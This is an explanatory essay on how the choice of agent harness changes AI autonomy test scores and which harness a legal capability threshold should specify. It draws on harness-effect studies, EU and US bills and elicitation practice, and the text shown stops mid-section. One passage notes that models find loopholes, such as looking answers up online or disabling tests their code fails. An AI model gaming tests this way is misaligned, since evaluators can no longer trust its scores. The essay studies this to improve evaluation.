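# Which agent harness a legal test of AI autonomy should use: the strongest known, the regulator's or the developer's own

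## What a legal autonomy test is and why the harness must be specified

In an autonomy test, an AI system attempts a set of tasks without human help, and the result determines whether a legal restriction applies. A system that scores above a set line might need a licence before release, or its developer might have to stop work on it. Legislators in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have passed or proposed rules that depend on what an AI system can do, and in part on how independently it can do it, but they have mostly left open how to measure this.

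Autonomy is hard to measure because a language model by itself only takes in text and produces more text. To act, it needs a harness, also called a scaffold, which is the software that runs the model's action loop, supplies tools and prompts, and manages its memory. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. The same model can pass an autonomy test in one harness and fail it in another, so a legislature that sets a pass mark without specifying the harness has not settled which models pass.

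### How a language model becomes an agent

According to the European Commission's published answers about the EU's AI Act, an AI agent must be able to take in input from its environment and carry out actions in response, such as calling other software. A harness gives a model that ability by running it in a loop. It sends the model a text containing the task, a list of the available tools and a record of everything so far. The model generates a reply that includes a request for an action, such as searching for a phrase, opening a file or running a program. The harness extracts the request, carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again with the longer record. The loop stops when the model's reply marks the task as finished or when the run hits a limit on steps, time or money.

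ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022, is about the simplest harness that works this way. At each turn the model writes brief reasoning and then one action. For general-knowledge questions, Yao and colleagues allowed three actions: search for a Wikipedia article, look up a phrase in it, and finish with an answer.

One of their examples asks what device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote was originally designed for. The model reasons that it should search for the remote first, and does so. The harness returns the opening sentences of the article, which mention a media program called Front Row. The model searches for "Front Row", but no article has exactly that title, so the harness returns a list of similar titles, including "Front Row (software)". The model searches for that, reads that the keyboard's function keys also control the program,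 and gives the keys as its answer in its fourth and final action.

Even in a harness this small, its designers' choices matter. They made failed searches return similar titles, whereas a bare error message might have ended the attempt. They limited each run to seven steps; a limit of three would have turned this success into a failure. When they tried the same question without the written reasoning, the model made the same three searches and then answered "yes". Later harnesses involve many more choices, such as how to shorten the record once it is too long for the model to read, and whether to make the model check its work before it finishes.

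### Time horizon and threshold

An autonomy test could simply count the tasks that a system completes. A common alternative is the time horizon, a measure that the nonprofit evaluator METR introduced in 2025: the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To find it, evaluators time skilled people on each task, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results. In simplified notation the curve is

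p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

A model with h at 16 hours and b at 1 completes half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, 80% of those that take 4 hours and 20% of those that take 64. Its time horizon is therefore 16 hours at a 50% success rate and 4 hours at an 80% rate, so a statute that mentioned a time horizon without a success rate would be ambiguous by a factor of four. These hours measure how long the tasks take a person, and the model itself may need only minutes.

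The threshold is the score at which the legal restriction begins to apply. Suppose a statute sets it at a 50% time horizon of 20 hours, and a model reaches 16 hours in a plain loop and 24 hours in a harness that makes it test its own work. The eight-hour gap is a harness effect, the difference in one model's score on the same tasks when only the harness changes. In this example, the choice of harness determines whether the restriction applies to the developer. If the statute doesn't specify a harness, a court has no way to choose between the two scores.

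### Laws and bills that turn on autonomy or capability

Regulators already have one measure that does not depend on the harness: the amount of computation used to train a model, which is in the developer's records. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its provider, if training took more than 10^25 operations. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a bill now before the US Congress uses the same figure to identify "advanced" AI. But computation only approximates what a model can do, and the drafters of both texts added criteria that concern capability directly.

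The European Commission can designate a model as one with systemic risk on grounds listed in Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act. Point (e) of the annex covers benchmarks and evaluations of the model, including its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. The Commission writes that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for a designation. The Act separates models from AI systems, and a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A harness is such a component, and the Commission accordingly regards an agent as typically a system with at least one general-purpose model inside it. The designation therefore applies to the model, although autonomy appears only once the model is in a harness, and Annex XIII does not specify a harness. The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act gives more detail on how evaluators should draw out a model's abilities.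 The Commission describes its thinking on agents in general as preliminary.

The American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It is not law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders and Casar's outline from earlier in September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and included any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" such abilities.

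That phrase matters for the choice of harness because moving a model from one harness to another is a modification, and often an easy one. A system could therefore fall under the definition because of what it would do in a harness that its developer never built. It is unclear how much work still counts as "easily", since rewriting a prompt takes an afternoon, while building a specialized harness may take a team several months. The phrase is best read as evidence of the sponsors' aim, because the outline predates the bill text and at least one part of the definition seems to have changed in between. Cappelletti describes the introduced bill as covering systems that exceed human ability and does not mention systems that match it.

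The bill also bans systems well short of superintelligence. In a November 2026 opinion piece for Reason magazine, Del Schlangen quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, whether inside or outside a company. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the capacity to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

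Schlangen objects that these definitions cover AI already in use. The sponsors' press release described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI", which is almost the same as the first banned trait. Schlangen also cites a November METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was used in research. Schlangen concedes that it is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

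The objection is fair, because the trait as quoted sets no threshold. It doesn't specify a harness either. A model in a chat window answers a researcher's questions, but the same model in a harness that can edit code and start training runs on a computing cluster may do a large part of the researcher's job. Neither the sponsors' outline nor the wording that Schlangen quotes specifies which of these setups has "the capacity to automate" research. The question may well remain after this bill is gone. Casar said in November that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI should be a priority for the next Congress, and pointed to S. 5493 when asked how it would work.

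An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, addresses autonomy more directly. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill defines superintelligence partly by long autonomous operation and provides for a programme of standardized evaluations.

The most careful drafting on autonomy is in a British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written by the campaigning non-profit ControlAI. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out. The bill lists four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring financial resources and developing high-risk technology. The test for each is whether the system can do it independently. A system meets that test if human involvement is nominal, if people merely supply resources,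 access or execution at the system's direction, or if they otherwise lack meaningful control over the steps that matter.

A separate provision makes it an offence to pursue automated AI research using systems that act with "material autonomy". A system does so when it determines or materially influences the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. Under this definition, the harness alone can determine whether a model has material autonomy. A model lacks it if the harness stops for human approval before every stage, but the same model has it if the approval step is removed, which in many harnesses means changing a single setting.

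Neither definition names a harness. The bill would let the Secretary of State make regulations prescribing "evaluation methods, thresholds or indicators" as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that a precursor skill has materially improved. Those regulations could include a rule about harnesses. The Secretary of State would also have to review the reasoning behind them at least every six months, which suggests that the drafters expected any method to need frequent revision.

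### Three things a test could measure

Words such as "capacity" and "capable" leave open what the test measures. An engine has a maximum output when tuned by the best tuner, an output on a standard test bench, and an output in the car that the manufacturer sells. All three figures can be correct. For an AI model, the corresponding quantities are what it could do in the best harness anyone can give it, what it does in a standard setting, and what the product on sale does.

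The legal texts lean in different directions here. "Can easily be modified to exhibit" reaches past the present form of a system to what it could do. The British provision for prescribed evaluation methods would suit a standard setting. A restriction on putting a system on the market could reasonably concern the product that customers get. A drafter has to pick, and each choice leads to a different rule for the harness:

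- The strongest-known rule requires the test to use the best elicitation known at the time, elicitation being technical work to bring out the full capability a model has, by means such as prompts, harness design and computing budget.
- The reference-harness rule requires every firm's model to take the test in one fixed, versioned harness that the regulator issues.
- The product-harness rule requires each model to take the test in the harness that its developer ships to customers.

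Fine-tuning, tools and network access, the number of copies of the model working in parallel, the scoring of repeated attempts, and any human help can also change a score. A comparison of the three harness rules has to hold these constant, and a statute would need to specify them whichever rule it adopted.

Three criteria matter most for a test with legal consequences. Reproducibility is whether another competent laboratory, following the same written method, gets a consistent result. Violations of S. 5493 could bring up to 20 years in prison, so a defendant would pay for a second test. Fairness between firms is whether equally capable models are treated equally whoever made them, even when one firm has spent far more than another on its harness or has trained its model to work in a particular one. Ageing is how quickly a test stops measuring what the legislature meant it to measure. A harness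 stays the same until someone revises it, while new models and new techniques for using them keep arriving, so a threshold that suits one year's harnesses may restrict the wrong models the next.

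## How much the harness changes a model's score

The choice between the three rules matters only if the harness makes a substantial difference to the score. If B(M, H) is the score of model M in harness H, on the same tasks and with the same budget, the harness effect of moving from H1 to H2 is

B(M, H2) − B(M, H1)

Studies with more than two harnesses usually report the gap between the best and the worst. That gap tends to grow as evaluators add harnesses, so a gap across six harnesses can't be directly compared with a gap across two.

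"The same budget" can mean that every harness has the same limit on steps, time or money, or that every harness uses the same amount. Most of the comparisons below meet the first condition at best. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in the Terminus 2 harness and 76.4% in Meta-Harness. But *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the median run fed the model about 79,000 tokens (fragments of text) in Terminus 2 and 755,000 in Meta-Harness. Some of the 13.5-point gap may therefore come from extra computation rather than better design.

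### Where the effect comes from

During a task, a model receives only the information its harness passes to it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of control engineering, where the model proposes actions and the harness is the controller that determines what the model sees next. If a command fails at step 10 and the harness passes the error on only at step 15, the model builds on a mistake for five steps. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it still can't respond to an error message it hasn't received.

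Planning is one source of the effect. Some harnesses make the model write a plan before it acts, or call the model a second time to review the result. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search the logs of 1,634 runs on three benchmarks for such behaviour. Runs in which the agent checked its own work, for example by writing a test for its code, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is only a correlation, and checking may be easier on tasks the model can already do.

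The evidence is mixed on whether giving an agent fewer tools improves its score. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from the web company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from fifteen to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. But *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites experiments in which restricting the tools changed the cost of a run but left the pass rate about the same.

Context management matters most when the record of a run is too long for the model to read at once. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which better context management by the harness nearly doubled the score of a small model limited to 20,000 tokens at a time.

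Error recovery had the clearest association with success in the logs that Kapoor and colleagues searched. Runs that recovered from a failed action were about 1.5 to 3 times as likely to succeed as runs that did not. Some failures have nothing to do with the model. For example, if a provider rejects a request because it has received too many at once, a harness that doesn't retry may record a wrong answer.

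A harness's rules for stopping can lower a model's score even after the model has done sensible work. In one benchmark, the task instructions required a blank answer if the agent could not find the information, but the harness's instructions required an answer and a mark that the attempt was unsuccessful. Some models followed the harness's instructions and explained what was missing, and the grading program counted the explanation as an attempted answer.

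### A controlled comparison on GAIA

Few studies change the harness and hold nearly everything else fixed. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, did so with GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace used the 53 questions of Level 1 and the 86 harder questions of Level 2. Five models attempted each question three times in each of three harnesses:

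- ReAct, the plain loop of reasoning and action.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which one call to the model writes a plan, another carries it out with tools, and a third judges the answer and can send it back.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without access to tools and a fresh call then follows it.

| Model | ReAct, Level 2 | Planner-actor-rater, Level 2 | Planner-then-executor, Level 2 | Gap, Level 2 | Gap, Level 1 |
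|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 25% | 26 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 4 |

The gaps are in percentage points, and the figures leave out attempts that a software defect spoiled.

Starace registered several predictions before collecting data. One was that at least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more on Level 1, and Haiku did. Another was that the strongest models would depend less on the harness. A statistical test confirmed that the harness's effect differs between models, but the prediction held only on the easier Level 1 questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models. On Level 2, Opus had the largest gap in the experiment.

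On Level 2 the models also made more tool calls in ReAct, averaging 22 per attempt compared with about 6 in planner-then-executor. When a tool call failed, 38% of ReAct attempts still ended in a correct answer, compared with 57% in planner-actor-rater and 51% in planner-then-executor. A rater may catch the error, or a written plan may still be usable after one failed step, but Starace could not test either explanation.

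The headline figure of 28 points depends on leaving out 314 attempts spoiled by a software defect. During the experiment, Anthropic's interface began to return an error code that the company's own software library could not read. The defect affected only Claude models in the two harnesses with a planner. Counting the spoiled attempts as failures reduces the Level 2 gap for Opus from 28 points to 14. On Level 1, it increases the gap from 3 points to 13.

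Leaving out the spoiled attempts assumes that they would have succeeded about as often as the rest. Starace traced the defect to attempts in which the software had already trimmed earlier material from the record. Those attempts were presumably long and probably on harder questions, so they might have succeeded less often even without the defect. Because of the defect and some smaller failures, 5,907 of the 6,255 planned attempts finished. Every incomplete combination of model and harness involved a Claude model.

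The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. A legal test that fixed the tools separately would remove some of the gap between ReAct and the others. The two harnesses with planners had identical tools, so comparing them gives a clearer measure of the harness's effect. The Level 2 gap between them is 26 points for Haiku, about 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, roughly the pattern Starace predicted. The evidence against the prediction comes mostly from comparisons in which the tools also changed. Gemini is an exception, because it is a leading model and still scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor than with planner-actor-rater.

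All five models ran with extended reasoning switched off to save money. A model that reasons at length may do some of the planning that a harness would otherwise impose, so the score gaps between harnesses could be smaller with reasoning on.

### Larger swings on public leaderboards

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, built by Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, shows much larger effects. Their paper covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. One benchmark is a set of 50 real software bugs. Most of the models attempted it in both SWE-Agent, a harness for repairing code, and a generalist harness that works the same way on every benchmark.

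When run in SWE-Agent, OpenAI's o4-mini on its low reasoning setting fixed 54% of the bugs, compared with 6% in the generalist harness. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12% with the same change of harness, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 54% to 42%. o3 fixed 23 bugs with SWE-Agent and none with the generalist harness, although the generalist run cost more. That zero suggests that o3 and the generalist harness barely worked together, and it is little evidence of whether o3 can repair software.

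A specialized harness does not always produce a higher score than a generalist one. On a benchmark about reproducing published research, the specialized harness produced the higher score in 9 of 12 comparisons, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning scored 24% in it and 38% in the generalist one. The harness can also change which model ranks higher. On a benchmark of live websites, GPT-5 scored 42% in a harness called SeeAct and 32% in one called Browser-Use, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% in SeeAct and 38% in Browser-Use.

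Most of these figures come from a single run, and each task on the software benchmark is worth two points. On the leaderboard's current page for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a second run of Claude Opus 4.1 in SWE-Agent scored 14 points above the first. The 12-point gap for that model could therefore be due to chance, but gaps of 34 to 48 points are too large to be.

Guo and colleagues collected results on the full SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 such bugs. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scores range from 33.6% to 53.6% across six harness entries. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, which they group together, scores range only from 73.2% to 77.6% across three open-source harnesses. Anthropic's own figure, from a harness it has not published, is 80.9%.

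These figures are weak evidence that the harness effect shrank from 20 points to about 4 as the models improved, because, as Guo and colleagues warn, they do not come from a controlled experiment. The lowest score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is labelled with the date of the model's first version, June 2024, whereas the later entries use the October version where they specify one. Without that score, the range is 49.0% to 53.6%, which is hardly wider than the range for Opus. The Opus range, by contrast, understates the harness effect because it mixes two models. The 73.2% belongs to Opus 4, which scored 67.6% in another harness, so its own gap is at least 5.6 points.

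### Whether the effect shrinks as models improve

Starace's Level 1 results and the SWE-bench figures for Opus both come from tasks that the strongest models had largely mastered. When a model already solves about 80% of a benchmark in a simple harness, a better harness can add little. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified with Mini-SWE-agent, a harness of roughly 100 lines of code, and 77.6% with OpenHands, which is far more elaborate. This small gap counts against the strongest version of Zhang and colleagues' argument from control engineering, since it suggests that a capable model can supply some of the planning and checking that an elaborate harness would provide.

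Harder tasks leave more room for the harness to change a model's score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, scores range across harnesses from 64.7% to 78.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex, from 58.0% to 76.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 59.4% to 80.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results in at least three harnesses. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 points, and 14 of the 20 models had a gap of at least 10 points. These are leaderboard entries, which may differ in prompts and budgets, but the gaps are not small, and all these models are newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

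*Harness-Bench* (2026) compared models' scores across seven harnesses. With a pass mark of 0.8 on each task, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.73). When only full credit counted, this relationship disappeared (+0.16). Strong models seem to get most of a task right in almost any harness, but whether they earn full credit still depends on the harness.

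A legal threshold is useful only if some models fall below it and others might exceed it, so the result will depend on tasks that leading models sometimes fail. The harness's effect on scores is likely to stay large on these harder tasks, even if it vanishes on last year's benchmarks.

Moderate gaps in percentage points can also become large gaps in time horizon. The curve for the time horizon can be rearranged as

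p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^b

so when b is 1, the horizon h rises in proportion to the odds of success on tasks of a given length t. Suppose a new harness raises a model's success on 16-hour tasks from 50% to 60%. The odds rise from 1 to 1.5, and the time horizon from 16 hours to 24, the same jump that crossed the threshold in the earlier example. It takes an effect smaller than the median gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0. An improvement from 56% to 84%, the size of the largest gap in Starace's study, would roughly quadruple the horizon.

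### Whether a score belongs to the model

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a benchmark score applies to one model in one harness, and that comparisons between models on long tasks are invalid unless the harness is known. They accept a comparison if every model runs in the same specified harness, or if the study varies both models and harnesses and reports how much each contributes.

The second kind divides the variation in scores into a part due to the model, a part due to the harness and an interaction, which arises when a harness helps one model more than another. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines these exactly. If μ is the average of all scores, α the model's average advantage over μ and β the harness's average advantage, the interaction is

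γ = the pair's average score − (μ + α + β)

Starace's data show why γ matters. On Level 2, with the spoiled attempts counted as failures, moving from ReAct to planner-then-executor raised Gemini's score by 17 points and lowered Haiku's by 9. The average change across the two models is only 4 points, which understates how much the harness affected each one.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that, for long tasks and models of comparable strength, the harness often accounts for at least as much of the variation in scores as the model. In one of their examples, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark in a standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Claude Code. They say an experiment on long tasks with comparable models would refute their claim if scores varied more between models than between harnesses.

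This claim depends largely on the restriction to comparable models. If a study includes only models of similar strength, the variation between them will be small almost by construction. There is good evidence for the narrower claim that a score depends on the combination of model and harness, which doesn't need that restriction.

One could still define a model's capability independently of any particular harness, as the highest score the model would reach in any possible harness. Nobody can try every harness, so any measured score is only a lower bound on that capability. Starace notes that METR describes its published time horizons as lower bounds.

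### The harness effect and the gain from a new model

Several studies support the objection that harness effects are minor compared with progress in the models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks to estimate the average effect of each model and each harness. The best and worst models were 45 points apart, and the best and worst harnesses were 9 points apart. *What Does a Harness Buy?* reports a similar result on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, where scores spanned 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness and 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model.

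Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found the opposite in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. After they controlled for the benchmark and the cost of a run, harnesses explained more of the variation in scores than models did. In the strongest cases, changing the harness cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy about 100-fold. The researchers estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a 100-fold reduction would equal about two years of algorithmic progress.

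These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Harbor-Index estimates average over models, so a harness that helps one model and hurts another looks neutral. The 45-point range also depends on how weak the weakest model in the sample is. Gundlach and colleagues compared most harnesses with a single generalist harness that did badly with several models. Controlling for cost also removes some of the difference between models, since stronger models tend to be more expensive.

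Successive models run in the same harness give a more direct comparison. In Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5 scored 35.2%, GPT-5.2 scored 54.0% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7%, gains of 19 and 11 points. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness is 13.6 points, so the harness effect is about as large as one generation of progress. It is small compared with several generations, and a very weak model will not overtake a very strong one by changing harness. If a regulator chose a weak harness over a strong one and kept the same threshold, the restriction could first apply one generation of models later than the legislature intended.

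## Requiring the strongest known elicitation

Under the strongest-known rule, a model's legal score is the best one that anybody knows how to get from it, even if the developer has never used the harness that produces it. In the notation used above, the rule is

S(M) = the largest B(M, H) for any H in K

where K is the set of known harnesses. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which harnesses belong in K.

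### Known to whom, at what cost and on what date

The narrowest reading limits K to published methods. Any firm can then look up which methods its model will be tested with, but the test leaves out firms' private harnesses, which may be the best ones. For example, Anthropic's unpublished harness for SWE-bench Verified outscored the open-source ones.

K could also include whatever the firm under test knows, which a prosecutor could prove from the firm's internal records. But a firm could then keep its score down by not looking for better harnesses, so the statute would also have to require firms to search for them.

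The widest reading of "known" also includes everything the regulator knows. A regulator that tests many models will see several firms' confidential harnesses, and may find that one firm's harness lifts another firm's model above the threshold. The firm that owns the model could not have predicted this, and the regulator might not be free to show it the harness that produced the result.

Cost matters both in building a harness and in running it. If the phrase "can easily be modified" stays in S. 5493, its drafters would have to deal with the cost of building one. A harness may also gain a few points by using ten times as much computation. Without a cap on running costs, the legal score would depend on a way of using the model that nobody would pay for. One natural cap is some multiple of the cost of hiring a person for the same task.

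The date could be the day the test starts, the day of release or any later day. *The Elicitation Game* points out that evaluators have sometimes drawn abilities out of a model long after its release, which is a good reason to keep the date open. But then a model can cross the threshold without having been changed itself.

### The EU Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) contains the nearest existing equivalent of this rule. Appendix 3.2 of its Safety and Security chapter, from July 2025, requires signatories whose models pose systemic risk to evaluate those models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", using techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation. The appendix lists scaffolding, tools, prompt engineering, fine-tuning and extra computation as examples.

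The glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of such models accept as the best at a given time. On a literal reading, a provider can't comply by doing what all its competitors do, and once they all adopt a new method, the state of the art has to lie beyond it. The definition leaves open whether a competitor's unpublished harness belongs to the forefront.

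The glossary gives slightly more guidance on how much effort is required. Elicitation should allow an accurate measurement of the full range of capabilities that "can likely be attained", which seems to exclude results that would take extraordinary effort or luck. There is no explicit cutoff date for which methods count as known, but signatories must complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market, so the cutoff is presumably the time of that assessment.

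Appendix 3.2 also sets two minimum levels:

- Evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the risk scenario they are studying.
- They must match the expected use of the model, including equivalent scaffolding and tools. This covers integrations that the provider plans or is considering, and those already in use for similar models if the provider knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

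These minimums can lead to different harnesses. A criminal group might build a specialized harness for attacking computer networks, while the model's expected use is as a coding assistant. A provider can test with both harnesses and report both scores, but a statute with one threshold would have to specify that the higher score counts.

The appendix does not describe how skilled a misuse actor is. Elsewhere, in discussing how to protect model weights, Samwald and colleagues describe an outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A drafter could use a similar description to limit K. The strongest known elicitation would then be the best that a team of a stated size, budget and skill could achieve using public knowledge.

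Appendix 3.2 sets how hard a provider should try to elicit a model's capabilities, and the provider then weighs the result with other evidence when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Two providers could both work at the forefront, get different scores for the same model and both comply. In an autonomy test, by contrast, one of those scores could trigger the restriction and the other not. The Code is also voluntary, according to the European Commission, but it helps firms meet binding obligations in the AI Act, which the Commission has had the power to enforce with fines since August 2026.

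### What developers report and promise

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. It found relevant information for three of the developers.

Anthropic reported flexible limits on computation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a harness that summarized its own record in one cybersecurity test, and prompts that staff revised after studying failures. Google DeepMind reported scaffolding for Gemini 2.5 Pro and exact time budgets for its tests of AI research. OpenAI reported scaffolding, prompting and custom training for GPT-5 "where relevant", but did not say which evaluations used which technique. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is "Not Mentioned".

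The firms behind the five blank entries may have done elicitation work without reporting it, but outsiders had no way to check. Even the three fuller reports would not let a regulator decide whether the work was state of the art, because a list of techniques gives little idea of how well the staff applied them or what else they tried.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, also serves as the company's public summary for the EU Code. In it, OpenAI promises "state-of-the-art evaluations" and treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because harnesses and elicitation techniques keep improving. The company adds "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept a risk. It has also treated some models as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out.

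OpenAI's approach is sensible for a company deciding on its own precautions, but a criminal court could hardly copy it. With a margin of 20%, a model whose best result in any harness was 17 hours would count as passing a 20-hour threshold, and its developer could face prison for a capability that nobody had demonstrated. A legislature that wants a margin can set a lower threshold instead. These promises may also change. OpenAI was preparing a new version of its separate Preparedness Framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

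### The argument for the rule

The case for requiring the strongest known elicitation rests on three premises:

1. The danger from a model depends on what anyone could get it to do.
2. A test with weaker elicitation understates that danger.
3. Evaluators can find the strongest known elicitation at a bearable cost.

Who can run the model determines whether the danger depends on what *anyone* could do with it. If a developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model), anybody can put the model in any harness, and the developer can't take it back when a better harness appears. If the developer sells access through a programming interface, customers still write their own harnesses, but the developer can watch for misuse and cut them off.

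The premise is much weaker for a closed model that customers can reach only through the developer's own product, because a researcher's harness adds nothing to what customers can do if they cannot connect it to the model. But the developer's control is rarely complete. A customer can write a short program that starts the product, reads the output and starts it again with new instructions, which is in effect a second harness around the first. Somebody might also steal the weights. The developer's own staff can run the model in any harness they like, which matters a great deal under a law such as S. 5493 that restricts development and possession as well as release.

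So the premise supports a slightly different rule, in which the test uses the strongest elicitation available to whoever can run the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes similar work, in which the institute runs experiments partly to estimate what different malicious actors could get from a model, given their technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. For open-weight models, this rule is the same as the original. For a closed product, the developer would have to prove that its controls work before the test could use a weaker harness.

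There is good evidence that weak elicitation understates what a model can do. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) collects several cases from computer security. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark reported 5% success on one class of memory bugs and 24% on a harder class. Researchers at Project Zero, a security team at Google, raised these figures to 100% and 76% with fairly simple changes to the agent. On another benchmark, GPT-4o's reported success rate was 40%, and a later team reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of work. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training computation would have.

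A plain harness understates some models' scores more than others, as Starace's results for Gemini and Claude Haiku showed. If it lowered every score by 10 points, the legislature could lower the threshold by 10 points and restrict exactly the same models. Because the error varies, no single correction would suit every model. A cautious threshold therefore can't fully replace a good search for the strongest harness, which is the better argument for the strongest-known rule.

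Heavy elicitation can also overstate ability. An evaluator who adjusts prompts for weeks may end up with a harness that works well on the test tasks and little else. Models also find loopholes, such as looking up the answers online or disabling a test that their code fails. A high score should count only after someone has read the logs.

### What contests show about the cost of searching

Some of the evidence on cost comes from two capture-the-flag contests that Petrov and Volkov's organisation, Palisade Research, held with the security training company Hack The Box in March 2025. In such contests, teams break into or decode prepared software to find a hidden string of text. Developers of AI agents competed against each other and against human teams.

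| Agent | Work on the harness | AI vs. Humans (20 challenges) | Cyber Apocalypse (62 challenges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | about 500 hours | 19 | 20 |
| Imperturbable | 17 hours | 19 | did not enter |
| Palisade's Claude Code | off-the-shelf product with a prompt | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade's React&Plan | from an earlier project | 14 | 2 |

For the first contest, AI vs. Humans, Palisade set the difficulty so that its own React&Plan agent would solve about half the challenges. Four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20, and 17 hours of work produced the same score as 500 hours. The whole prize pool was $7,500, which suggests that a regulator could discover a lot of hidden capability for very little money.

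In the larger contest, about two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with external machines, and Palisade had not designed its harnesses for that. Claude Code solved a quarter as many challenges as CAI. They had tied a week earlier mostly because that test was too easy to separate the agents. The agents may have run on different models, so the gap can't be attributed to the harnesses alone, but it is still a reason not to call a harness the strongest known on the basis of one kind of task.

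The prize money also understates the cost. If CAI's developers had won the entire pool, they would have earned $15 for each hour they spent on the harness. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build AI for offensive security, and none accepted, although one it had not invited did enter. Petrov and Volkov suspect that such firms have little need to prove themselves in public. A regulator that relied on contests could therefore miss the best-equipped teams. A licensing test would also take place before the model was on the market, when an open contest would be hard to hold, so the regulator might have to limit entry to vetted teams under confidentiality agreements.

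Good elicitation thus seems to cost little compared with training a leading model. Becoming confident that nobody knows a stronger method costs more, and that confidence depends on how the evaluators search and when they stop.

### How to search and when to stop

The AI Security Institute regards elicitation as partly a craft, but its protocol is fairly orderly. Researchers set a baseline, run a small pilot and decide in advance how they will analyse the results. They find and fix glaring failures, then work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also record what did not work so that colleagues don't repeat it.

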